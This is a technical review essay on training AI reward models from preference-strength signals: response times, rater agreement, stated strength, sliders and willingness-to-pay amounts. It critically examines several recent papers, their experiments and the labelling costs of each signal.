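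The model also assumes that decisions are fast because preferences are strong. But a rater may choose quickly between two passport guides that differ by one misspelt word, and the model would infer a large gap between them. Response time is probably better evidence of how easy a comparison is, and therefore how confident the rater is, than of how much the difference matters.

### Learning rewards from timed choices

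Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, turn the ratio of choice to time into a training loss. If $z$ is the choice (+1 or −1), $t$ is the time and $g$ is the model's prediction of $\Delta/a$, the loss for one comparison is

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12\,t\,g^2 - z\,g$$

The loss, averaged over many comparisons of the same pair, is lowest when $g$ equals the average choice divided by the average time. The method doesn't need the full distribution of times. It also remains valid if raters start with a random leaning towards one side, as long as these leanings average to zero.

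One test of the method used real response times from an experiment in which people chose between a smaller amount of money now and a larger amount later. For each person, the model was fitted to 100 choices and their response times, then used to predict another 40 choices. It predicted the wrong choice 6% of the time on average, less often than a model fitted to choices alone. It also estimated people to be more patient than the choices-only model did. It predicted response times less well. About 95% of the actual times fell within one standard deviation of the prediction, which suggests that the predicted spread was too wide.

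Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, start from the same ratio but also train a model to predict the mean time for each pair. Mistakes in that prediction could distort the rewards, so they designed a loss that largely cancels them. With the barrier at 1, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = \big(z - (t - \hat t\,)\,\tilde\Delta - \hat t\,\Delta\big)^2$$

where $\hat t$ is the predicted time and $\tilde\Delta$ is a rough first estimate of the gap, for example from an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. If the first estimate is correct, setting Δ equal to it makes the two terms with $\hat t$ cancel and leaves $z - t\Delta$, which averages to zero at the true gap. A small error in the predicted time therefore has very little effect.

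Sawarni and colleagues prove that when rewards are weighted sums of features, the choice-only method's error can grow exponentially with the size of the rewards, while their method's error grows far more slowly. This fits the table above, where the information from choices falls sharply at large gaps.

All their experiments use simulated choices and response times, including the one based on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of AI-generated images. That experiment used the dataset's images, but took the reward gaps from PickScore, an existing reward model, and generated the choices and times with the drift–diffusion model. Their method had lower error than training on choices alone. This shows that the loss works if people behave as the drift–diffusion model assumes, but it doesn't test that assumption.

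### Timing raters who want different things

The ratio method can fail when raters have different preferences. In the earlier example, 30% of raters have a gap of +3 in favour of output A and 70% have a gap of −1. The average gap is +0.2, but most votes go against A. With a barrier of 0.5, which gives the standard Bradley–Terry choices, dividing the average choice by the average time leads to an estimated gap of −0.13. Times are always positive, so the estimate always has the same sign as the average choice.

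Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, solve this by weighting each answer by its own time before averaging:

$$\hat\mu = \frac1n\sum_i z_i\,w_a(t_i)$$

They derive a weight function $w_a$ for which the average of $z\,w_a(t)$ equals the gap for every rater, however strong that rater's preference is. Averaging over a mixed crowd therefore gives the average gap, which is +0.2 in the example. This works even if each rater is anonymous and answers only once.

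The weights fall steeply with time. With a barrier of 1, so that an indifferent rater takes 1 unit of time on average, an answer has a weight of 3.0 after 0.25 units, 1.0 after 0.5 units and 0.16 after 1 unit. This is a serious weakness for paid labelling, because a spammer who clicks immediately would appear to have extremely strong preferences. If an indifferent rater takes 10 seconds on average, an accidental click after half a second counts as much as 19 answers given after five seconds.

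The method also requires a value for the barrier, which Echenique and colleagues estimate from the average of $e^{-\lambda t}$ for a large λ. That average depends mostly on the shortest times, so fast clicks would distort this estimate too. Echenique and colleagues also assume that all raters share one barrier. If the minority in the example answered quickly because they were less cautious, the method would overestimate the strength of their preferences.

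In simulations, the estimates that used response times kept improving as the number of answers grew, while the Bradley–Terry estimates settled on the wrong value. The researchers also used 13,793 real choices made by 98 people in the money experiment. They fitted a choice model to each person separately, averaged the results, and tested how closely each method recovered that average from anonymous answers. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match in direction, was about 0.998 with response times and between 0.993 and 0.994 without them. These correspond to angles of about 4 and 6.5 degrees, so response times improved estimates that were already close.

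### Ranking comparisons by strength

Kaufmann and colleagues' ResponseRank method makes much weaker assumptions about time. It uses only the order of response times, and only within groups where the times are comparable, such as one rater's comparisons. A slow reader's quickest choices can then count as strong preferences even if a fast reader would have made them sooner. The method also works with other signals of strength, including graded labels.

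For each group, the method sorts the comparisons from strongest to weakest. Let $\Delta_j$ be the predicted gap in favour of the chosen output in the comparison ranked $j$. The loss for a group of $k$ comparisons is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\frac{e^{\Delta_j}}{1+\sum_{i=j}^{k}e^{\Delta_i}}$$

This is the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to rankings. Here, each ranked item is a whole comparison. The 1 in the denominator represents an imaginary comparison with a gap of 0. It is always ranked last, which pushes the score of every chosen output above that of the rejected one. With only one comparison in the group, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry loss, so a developer can mix comparisons that have a strength signal with others that don't.

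Suppose a rater makes one choice much faster than another, but the reward model gives the faster choice a gap of 1 and the slower one a gap of 2. The Bradley–Terry loss would widen both gaps, with pulls of 0.27 on the faster choice's gap and 0.12 on the slower one's. ResponseRank treats the faster choice as the stronger preference, so it widens that gap with a pull of 0.76 and narrows the other with a pull of 0.55. Both choices still count as correct, but the loss now pushes the faster choice towards having the larger gap.

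In simulations with 50 training comparisons from five groups of differing speed, this improved the predicted choices and the learned gap sizes. When a drift–diffusion model generated the data, accuracy rose from 76.3% to 77.7%, and the correlation between true and learned gap sizes rose from 0.50 to 0.56. When a Bradley–Terry model generated the choices and the response times were generated separately with less noise, accuracy rose from 76.9% to 80.8% and the correlation from 0.53 to 0.68.

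Grouping the comparisons was essential when raters' speeds differed. Putting all the comparisons into one ranking lowered the correlations to 0.33 and 0.38, well below those for plain Bradley–Terry. A developer may therefore do better to ignore response times than to treat a hasty rater's speed as a sign of strong preference.

### Three signals compared on MultiPref

MultiPref, the dataset of chatbot comparisons, allows a test on real raters because it records time, stated strength and four labels for each pair. To imitate an ordinary dataset, Kaufmann and colleagues picked one of the four labels at random as the training choice, and they discarded ties. They trained reward models from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, repeating each method 30 times with different random splits of the data.

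| Signal used for ranking | RewardBench 2 score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6% | ±1.0 |
| Agreement among raters | 55.6% | ±0.9 |
| Stated strength | 53.2% | ±1.2 |
| Random order | 47.7% | ±1.7 |
| Response time | 47.2% | ±2.0 |

Agreement raised the score by 3.0 points, mainly through gains in safety, mathematics and the Ties part of the benchmark. Each method was run 30 times, so this is much stronger evidence than most comparisons of graded losses, which use single runs.

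The agreement signal includes stated strength by counting a clear preference as 1 and a slight one as 0.5. If two raters clearly prefer output 1, one slightly prefers it and one slightly prefers output 2, the score is (2 + 0.5 − 0.5)/4, or 0.5. Counting a slight preference as 0.25 or 0.75 instead made little difference.

Measuring agreement also requires three more labels per pair, so some of the gain could have come from the extra information. To test this, the researchers used the same information to make soft labels for the Bradley–Terry loss. Using the agreement scores as targets raised the RewardBench 2 score by 0.5 points, and using the raters' average preference lowered it by 0.4, but neither change was significant. The ranking seems to have made better use of the extra labels than soft targets did.

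Agreement is still not a true measure of strength. ResponseRank would rank the comparison of the two passport guides among the strongest, and would treat a pair as a weak preference if it divided raters with strong but opposite tastes.

Stated strength raised the score by 0.6 points, which is well within chance (p = 0.414). MultiPref has only two strengths, "slight" and "clear", so most rankings could contain only two comparisons. A third of the comparisons could not be matched with a differently labelled one from the same rater, so the method treated them as ordinary Bradley–Terry comparisons. The strength labels did contain some useful information, since ranking by stated strength scored 5.5 points higher than ranking at random.

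Much of the apparent benefit of stated strength on familiar kinds of data may come from preventing overfitting. Stated strength appeared to help more on held-out MultiPref pairs, where accuracy rose from 70.9% to 73.9%, but plain Bradley–Terry reached 74.2% when the researchers stopped training after two passes through the data instead of three. Even random rankings raised accuracy to 72.2%.

Ranking by response time did no better than ranking at random, and both did much worse than ignoring strength. This may be partly because MultiPref's recorded times include the time raters spent scoring separate qualities and giving reasons, as well as choosing. For a typical rater, time had a correlation of 0.47 with text length but only −0.08 with agreement. Grouping comparisons by length as well as by rater weakened the correlation with agreement to −0.05. A fairer test would stop timing when the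 rater chooses and ask for reasons afterwards.

A poor signal can make results considerably worse, particularly with long rankings. Shuffling half of the agreement scores made the full method perform worse than Bradley–Terry, while a version that ranked only two comparisons at a time was much more robust. Ranking pairs of comparisons is therefore safer when the signal's quality is unknown, although longer rankings worked better with clean agreement scores.

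The only evidence about trained policies comes from four simulated control tasks, which used the true differences in reward as the strength signal. Without added noise, ResponseRank led to a higher final reward in three tasks, but with only five runs per method, the differences were often within the margin of error. Kaufmann and colleagues did not train a chatbot on the new rewards.

### The cost of each signal

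Better signals may not be worth buying if the money could pay for more pairs. Participants in the study of ChatGPT answers earned \$14 an hour for a half-hour task with up to 15 comparisons, which puts the price of a label at roughly 47 cents. The comparisons themselves probably cost less, because the half hour included preparing a personal profile.

| Signal | Labels for 1,000 pairs | Cost at 47 cents per label |
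|---|---|---|
| Winner only | 1,000 | \$470 |
| Response time | 1,000, with a timer | \$470 |
| Stated strength | 1,000, with a finer choice | Slightly over \$470 |
| Repeating 5–8% of pairs | 1,050–1,080 | \$490–\$510 |
| Agreement among four raters | 4,000 | \$1,880 |

Repeats measure how reliable the raters and the scale are, but they don't provide a strength for every pair. They could be used, with little effort, to check whether stated strength or response time should be given any weight before training on it.

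Kaufmann and colleagues call their method data-efficient because ranking by agreement matched the final Bradley–Terry score on RewardBench 2 with about 30% fewer pairs. But each of those pairs needed four labels, so the method used about 2.8 times as many labels as Bradley–Terry.

Their results for smaller training sets allow a comparison at equal cost, because four labels on a quarter of the pairs cost the same as one label on every pair. With agreement rankings, the reward model scored 37.7% on RewardBench 2 with 20% of the pairs and 41.2% with 30%. Bradley–Terry scored 52.6% with one label on all of them. On held-out MultiPref pairs, the agreement method was slightly ahead, at 74.5% and 75.0%, compared with 74.2% for Bradley–Terry stopped after two passes. The smaller datasets also meant fewer training steps, which may have lowered their RewardBench 2 scores. Still, a developer who wants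 a reward model to work on new kinds of prompts should probably get more pairs labelled before paying for extra labels on each one.

The advantage on RewardBench 2 disappeared when the researchers removed the agreement scores from about three quarters of the data, so saving money by collecting extra labels for only some of the pairs may not work. Agreement scores are therefore most attractive when a developer already needs several labels per pair for another reason, such as estimating each rater's reliability.

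## What do sliders and money amounts add?

Grades, response times and rankings show only roughly how much better one output is than another. Some researchers ask raters for a number instead, usually a slider position or an amount of money.

Such numbers matter when a developer must trade quality on one prompt for quality on another. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example with three prompts. On one prompt, model A avoids a serious medical error, which is worth 100 units. On the other two, model B has slightly better spelling and style, worth 0.2 units each. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, but model A is better by 99.6 units in total.

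If training could produce the better output on every prompt, it would be enough to know which output won each comparison. Whitfill and Slocum try to show that training can't do this by tracking 100 held-out pairs through a DPO run, where 27 pairs ended with a higher loss than they started with. But DPO starts with an implied reward gap of 0 on every pair, so a higher loss only means that the model now ranks the pair against its label. The model's accuracy is therefore 73%, which is normal with noisy labels and doesn't show that it sacrificed some prompts for others.

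*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) describes a more convincing source of tradeoffs. A language model can't always distinguish in advance which maths problems need careful checking, so it has to use the same approach for many problems. If raters slightly prefer clean, direct answers on easy problems, training on win counts could remove the checking that hard problems need.

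### Comparing one difference with another

Economists long doubted that strength of preference could be measured. According to Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, the dominant view, ordinalism, is that preferences only rank options and that choices reveal only this ranking. In 1935, for example, R. G. D. Allen objected that only introspection or questioning could show how strong a preference is.

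Suppes and Winet (1955), in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, consider a person who can compare differences between options, for example by judging that the step from $x$ to $y$ is no larger than the step from $z$ to $w$. They list eleven conditions on such judgments, including that the judgments are transitive and that any two options have a midpoint. If the conditions hold, the judgments determine the person's utilities up to the choice of a zero point and a unit.

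For example, if the worst output has a utility of 0 and the best has a utility of 1, an output that is as far above the worst as it is below the best must have a utility of 0.5. The midpoint between that output and the best has a utility of 0.75, and so on. As on a temperature scale, ratios of differences are meaningful, but a single value depends on where we put zero.

Suppes and Winet also suggest ways to get these judgments from behaviour. If a housewife has been given a toaster and a floor waxer, and can swap either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender, her choice shows which swap she considers the bigger improvement. One could also compare how much a person would pay for each improvement. The payments must rise with the difference, but they need not be proportional to it. Suppose a rater would pay \$6 to go from output A to B and \$6 to go from B to C, but only \$10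 to go straight from A to C. The equal payments put B halfway, so the gap from A to C is twice the gap from A to B. Treating dollars as units of utility would make it only 1.67 times as large.

Kaufmann and colleagues mention a similar method for training reward models, DistQ, in which people pick the easier of two comparisons and then judge that one. But an easy comparison doesn't always mean a strong preference, as the pair with one misspelt word shows.

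### How a slider narrows the possible rewards

In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) had people teach a robot arm how to serve a drink. A user watches two movements and sets a slider anywhere from −1 (strongly prefers the second) to 1 (strongly prefers the first). The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the arm's speed and the type of drink, and the robot has to learn the weights.

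Let $G$ be the largest reward gap between any two of the robot's movements, according to this user. The model assumes that the user pushes the slider all the way once the gap reaches some fraction $\rho$ of $G$, the saturation point, and scales smaller gaps in proportion:

$$\psi = \max\left(-1,\ \min\left(1,\ \frac{\Delta}{\rho G}\right)\right)$$

The user's hand or judgment then adds Gaussian noise to $\psi$, and the slider rounds the result to the nearest step. With $G = 10$ and $\rho = 0.5$, a gap of 2 gives a position of 0.4. If the noise adds 0.13 and the slider has steps of 0.1, the robot receives 0.5. A slider with steps of 1 has only three positions, so it works like a choice with an "About Equal" button.

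Without noise, the robot learns from a choice only that the gap is above zero. If the person sets a slider to 0.4, the robot learns that the gap is exactly $0.4\rho G$, and if they set it to 1, that the gap is at least $\rho G$. Suppose the robot is learning two weights and already knows $\rho G$. A choice rules out the possible weights on one side of a line, while a slider answer between the ends leaves only the weights on a single line. In practice the robot has to learn $\rho G$ too, but even before it does, it can infer from positions of 0.2 and 0.6 on two pairs that the second gap is three times the first.

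Wilde and colleagues prove that, for the same questions, the worst estimate consistent with the slider answers is never worse than the worst estimate consistent with the choices. The proof assumes that users follow the model without error.

### Testing sliders

The first test of the method used 284 simulated users of a driving program with ten features. After 20 questions, it measured how closely the estimated weights matched the true ones (1 is a perfect match) and what share of the best achievable reward the resulting behaviour earned.

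| How the program picked questions | Match, three-way choice | Match, slider | Reward, three-way choice | Reward, slider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most informative | 0.79 | 0.90 | 98% | 100% |
| Largest possible regret | 0.67 | 0.75 | 96% | 100% |
| Random | 0.63 | 0.77 | 93% | 99% |

(These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives slightly different ones, such as 0.77 and 0.86 in the first row.)

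The noise in these simulations had a standard deviation of 0.1. When Wilde and colleagues tested the slider on three people, a value of 0.35 best predicted their answers. For a pair with a true position of 0.3, a slider answer carries as much Fisher information about the gap as seven or eight three-way answers if the noise is 0.1, but only as much as 1.6 if it is 0.35. In simulations with noise of 0.3, learning from the slider still worked better than learning from choices.

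They then ran two studies with real users, who watched videos of the robot online and answered ten questions with each method. The first study had 18 people and used random questions. The second had 14 and used informative ones.

| | Study 1, choice | Study 1, slider | Study 2, choice | Study 2, slider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood of ten new slider answers | −51.2 | −36.2 | −46.0 | −28.8 |
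| Rating of the robot's final movement (1–5) | 3.9 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Ease of answering (1–5) | 4.5 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Expressiveness (1–5) | 4.1 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 4.3 |

Rewards learned from sliders predicted new answers much better than rewards learned from choices (p < 0.001). But the slider-trained models did only roughly as well as assigning equal probability to each of the slider's 21 positions, which would score −30.4 if the paper uses natural logarithms. The choice-trained models were badly overconfident. Testing on slider answers might also favour the models trained on them, although these models still did better in the first study when half of the test answers were three-way choices (p < 0.05).

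Neither method led to final robot movements that users liked significantly more. Wilde and colleagues suggest that the task was too easy, because ten questions of either kind were enough to find a good movement. Users found choices easier to give than slider answers (p < 0.01) and, surprisingly, no less expressive.

### The ordinal impossibility theorem

Whitfill and Slocum make a stronger argument for collecting numbers. They prove that no algorithm can always select the best model that training could produce if it is given only the winner of each comparison.

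The proof uses just two models and two prompts. Model 1 gives the better output on the first prompt and model 2 on the second. Two developers agree on both winners, but one cares more about the first prompt and the other about the second. Their labels are identical, and would stay identical if they gave more of the same kind, so any algorithm must select the same model for both developers, and that model will be wrong for one of them.

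This problem arises even when everybody agrees, because it concerns how one developer weighs different prompts. Whitfill and Slocum also show that rewards can have a different zero for each prompt but must use the same unit across all prompts.

Zhao and colleagues treat a language model as a set of skills, and training as learning which skill to use for which prompt. They prove that for any such model and any training algorithm, there are goals for which the trained model is worse than the best achievable one, even with unlimited, error-free comparisons, by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of skills. This is a worst case, so we can't infer much from it about how much ordinary training loses.

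The theorems also don't show that raters have to give numbers, because both assume that every comparison is between two outputs for the same prompt. A rater could answer "Would you rather fix the wrong dose or these two spelling mistakes?" without giving a number, and the answer would settle the tradeoff directly. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* shows that choices between lotteries over outcomes also determine the relative sizes of rewards, even when the person never makes a mistake. Whitfill and Slocum themselves suggest lotteries for future work.

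### Could noisy choices reveal the sizes?

The impossibility theorem assumes that each label is a fixed fact about which output is better. But real raters make mistakes, and under the Bradley–Terry model the frequency of those mistakes shows how much better one output is than the other. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) notes that enough repeated comparisons from a single set of utilities would recover those utilities up to a constant, and so identify the best option, but that this doesn't carry over to a mixture of unlabelled users who may each answer only once.

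Zhao and colleagues report that their limit still holds under Bradley–Terry noise with "linear scores". If this means that the odds of a choice equal the ratio of the two utilities, the limit holds because multiplying every utility on one prompt by 100 would leave the choice probabilities unchanged. In the standard formula, the probabilities depend on the difference between rewards, so the same multiplication would change them. However, they can be used to compare gaps across prompts only if β is the same on every prompt.

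Whitfill and Slocum's best reply to the argument from noise is that choice frequencies don't measure importance, since nearly everyone will reject both an obvious misspelling and dangerous medical advice. They also point out that most datasets have only one label per pair, but this reply is weaker because a reward model can pool similar pairs.

Their third reply seems wrong. They say that the Bradley–Terry model implies a logistic distribution for the values that raters assign, and that the amounts they collected are more sharply peaked than that. But the model assumes logistic errors around each pair's true gap and does not specify how the true gaps are distributed across a dataset. A peaked distribution may mean only that most pairs have small true gaps.

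### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum measured preference strength directly by asking raters for their willingness to pay, the most they would spend to get the better output instead of the worse one. Five raters gave over 25,000 of these judgments on pairs from Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF. The raters reported that naming an amount made each comparison take about 6–10% longer. If pay rises in proportion, a 47-cent label would cost 50 to 52 cents, so asking for an amount is far cheaper than collecting several labels per pair.

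One pair with a high value, 6.34 after rescaling, compared a full answer to a question about data structures with a spreadsheet error message. A pair valued at 0.13 compared two accurate explanations of the term "nuclear family", one more formal and informative than the other. These judgments are sensible, but the first pair is so lopsided that almost any measure of strength would detect the difference.

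To train on the amounts, Whitfill and Slocum replaced the DPO loss with a squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = (d - w)^2$$

Here $d$ is the policy's implied reward gap in favour of the better output and $w$ is the rescaled amount. At the start of training $d$ is 0 and the pull is $2w$, so the pull from the data-structures pair is 49 times that from the nuclear-family pair. With the scaled loss for graded labels, this ratio is at most 3. The pull falls to zero when $d$ reaches $w$ and reverses when $d$ exceeds $w$.

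Whitfill and Slocum prove that reinforcement learning on rewards fitted this way selects the best model, given enough data. The proof assumes that amounts are proportional to value, so an improvement worth \$5 is as good as five improvements worth \$1 each. This assumption is stronger than Suppes and Winet's, but reasonable for sums that are small compared with a person's income.

### Does the lower prediction error mean much?

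On held-out pairs, the model trained on amounts predicted the amounts with 56% lower squared error than ordinary DPO. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that the amounts contain information that choices lack. This is probably true, but the comparison is unfair because only the model trained on amounts was trained to minimise this error.

Whitfill and Slocum did rescale the amounts to have the same standard deviation as the gaps from Bradley–Terry models. Matching the spread isn't enough, however. Suppose the amounts have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a model's gaps have a correlation of 0.3 with them. If the gaps have a standard deviation of $k$, the mean squared error is

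$$1 + k^2 - 0.6k$$

| Standard deviation of the predicted gaps | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 (always predicting no difference) | 1.00 |
| 0.3 (the best scale) | 0.91 |
| 1 (the same spread as the amounts) | 1.40 |
| 1.4 | 2.12 |

Shrinking the gaps from a spread of 1 to 0.3 cuts the error by 35% without adding any information. Starting from a spread of 1.4, it cuts the error by 57%, about the same as the reported difference of 56%. Training on squared error finds the right amount of shrinkage automatically, but nothing in training on choices ensures this. Whitfill and Slocum don't describe fitting a scale to the DPO gaps before the comparison. Fitting one on separate pairs, or reporting correlations, would show how much of the 56% comes from better knowledge of preference strength.

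### Training on amounts instead of choices

Whitfill and Slocum's most convincing experiment used real people and a very small training problem. Raters saw two models that differed on only three prompts. They gave a choice and an amount for each prompt, then said which model they preferred overall. Each training method used the answers to the individual prompts to choose a mixture of the two models. The test was whether the mixture gave more weight to the model that the rater preferred overall.

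Training on amounts got this right in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for DPO. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, training on amounts was right 92% of the time and DPO 33%. These percentages add up to more than 100% because either answer counted as right when the rater had no preference. They imply 12 such cases, which leaves 32 where only training on amounts was right and 4 where only DPO was. This is good evidence that people's amounts help predict their own tradeoffs, though Whitfill and Slocum piloted several designs and expanded the one with promising results.

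In a larger experiment with simulated labels, a reward model supplied the "true" reward of each output. The researchers trained a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters either on the exact gaps between rewards or, using DPO, on the winners alone. Training on the gaps improved the average reward by about 50% more than DPO did, and reached a higher reward in 2,000 steps than DPO did in 14,000. But unlike real raters' labels, the simulated amounts and choices contained no errors. Error-free choices also put DPO at a disadvantage, because it could have learned about the sizes of the gaps from mistakes. The experiment therefore shows only the most that amounts could add.

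Finally, Whitfill and Slocum trained the same model on the real amounts. It ranked 51.6% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 51.1% when trained with DPO, so both were close to guessing. Training on amounts did better than DPO on pairs where the better output had an advantage in substance (47.2% against 44.8%) and worse where the advantage was in style (55.6% against 66.7%), as one would expect if it gives priority to important differences. A language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, classified the pairs by type of advantage.

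The win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 3.8% to 5.9%. Whitfill and Slocum describe this as almost 55% more wins, but the benchmark has 500 prompts, so the increase is only about ten wins and could be due to chance.

The results also depend heavily on the penalty weight τ. In the last two columns, pairs count in proportion to their stated amounts.

| τ | DPO | Amounts | DPO, weighted | Amounts, weighted |
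|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.0% | 65.0% | 47.2% | 75.6% |
| 0.1 | 51.1% | 51.6% | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| 0.25 | 34.0% | 34.0% | 22.8% | 28.2% |

Amounts did at least as well as choices in every row, which is encouraging, but the experiment is weak evidence for either method until someone explains two of its results. First, an accuracy of 34% is far below guessing, and a change in τ alone shouldn't make a model systematically pick the worse output. Second, Whitfill and Slocum say they used a τ of 0.1 because it improved performance, yet training on amounts did much better at 0.01.

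### Are amounts comparable between people?

The payments were hypothetical, but Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which hypothetical and real payments were not very different. If a rater doubles every amount, the tradeoffs stay the same because only the unit changes. Uneven exaggeration would distort the tradeoffs, for example if a rater names a large sum for a safety fix because it seems the responsible answer. The task is also rather artificial, since the rater prices an answer to somebody else's question.

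Raters differ in how freely they name large sums, so Whitfill and Slocum divided each rater's amounts by that rater's standard deviation. They justify this by their result that multiplying all rewards by the same number is harmless, but the division uses a different number for each rater. Because each pair in the training data has only one rater, the division can also remove real differences in importance between pairs. Suppose one rater values two medical pairs at \$20 and \$60, and another values two spelling pairs at \$0.20 and \$0.60. After the division, both raters' amounts are 1 and 3, and the information that medical errors matter more is lost.

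Assigning pairs to raters at random would mostly prevent this, because each rater would see a similar mix of serious and trivial differences. Raters would still be treated as caring equally on average. That is a sensible correction if the developer treats raters as stand-ins, but a developer who wants to weigh different people's interests is deciding whose preferences count for how much. The amounts can't determine that, because Suppes and Winet's result fixes the unit separately for each person, so one person's answers don't show how their unit compares with anyone else's.

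Whitfill and Slocum also collected some labels that weren't in money. They gave one reference improvement a value of 1, asked raters to value other improvements relative to it, and combined these answers with the money amounts in the dataset. A shared reference could make raters' answers easier to compare if they all value the reference improvement about equally.

Agreement was about 67% on a small set of pairs that several raters judged. This figure appears to describe the choice of winner, and Whitfill and Slocum don't report agreement on the amounts. A direct test of that would have all five raters put a value on the same 100 pairs, then check whether one scaling factor per rater is enough to make their amounts match. At about 50 cents a label, the test would cost \$250.
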